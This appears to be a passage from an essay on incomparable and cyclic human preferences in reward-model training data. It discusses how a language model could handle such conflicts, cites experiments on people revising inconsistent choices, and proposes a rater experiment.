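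Broome's argument about meaning doesn't rule out gaps, because a transitive relation can leave pairs unranked. More information doesn't always close them either, as Nielsen and Rigotti found with their gambles. Gaps can matter in practice even though anyone who must choose will choose something, because the choice need not express a ranking. The writer who picks Kyoto today might pick Rome tomorrow without having changed her mind. A reward model that records today's choice as a preference wrongly represents her as ranking Kyoto above Rome.

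### What a model can do with a conflict

The best way to handle conflicting preferences depends on why they conflict. If the ranking depends on what the person wants from the response, the model should ask. A writer who submits a short story can usually say whether she wants a full list of faults or some encouragement.

Asking takes the user's time, but the alternatives can fit badly. Suppose three groups of users hold the three moral rankings that Chawla and colleagues found, in the same proportions of 59%, 26% and 15%. A model that always followed the largest group's ranking would suit 59% of users. A model that drew a ranking at random in those proportions would suit only

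0.59² + 0.26² + 0.15² ≈ 44%.

Over many conversations, randomising gives every group the answer it prefers some of the time, but it makes an individual user less likely to get an answer that suits her. It makes most sense when the model can give only one response and cannot ask the user what she prefers, and when there is good reason not to favour the majority every time.

If the user can't say what would settle the matter, the model can show her two or more responses and explain how they differ. This is a natural way to handle a gap because it doesn't treat one response as better. It also helps with cycles, because a user who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may not find them equally attractive when she sees all three together. Her choice among the three provides information that pairwise data don't contain.

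In a long editing session, a model might shorten a report a little at a time, with the user approving each version because she doesn't miss the few words it cut. After fifty rounds she may find the report useless, much as the man in Quinn's example regrets the final setting. As a precaution, the model could occasionally offer to compare the latest version with the original, so that the user can stop or go back.

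### Would people revise their cycles?

The three explanations make different predictions about what one person would do if researchers had her judge all three pairs and then showed her the result:

| What researchers do | Mistakes | Several sound rankings | Reflective preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the three comparisons | Most cycles disappear or change | Each sitting gives a consistent ranking, apart from slips | The same cycle returns |
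| Show her a cycle | She corrects it | She says which purpose or viewpoint she had in mind each time | She keeps it and can explain why |
| Offer "cannot compare" | She rarely uses it after careful thought | She uses it less once the purpose is clear | She still uses it for some pairs |
| Return a week later | Her correction stands | Her ranking depends on the purpose | The cycle or gap is still there |

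Economists have run experiments close to this. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When participants' choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the principle. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball had earlier confronted students with inconsistencies in their hypothetical choices about retirement savings. The students' reconsidered choices were more consistent on most of the principles tested.

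These results support treating many inconsistencies as mistakes. But they cover several principles, so they don't give a rate for cycles alone. People may also revise a choice partly because a researcher has drawn attention to it.

No published experiment seems to have shown raters their own cycles among language model responses, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Raters could compare three responses to a prompt in all three pairs, twice. Those who repeated a cycle could then revise a judgement, keep all three, or mark a pair as impossible to compare. The researchers would need to repeat the comparisons later without a reminder. If a rater who had revised a judgement returned to the old cycle, the revision probably reflected a wish to look consistent more than a change of mind.
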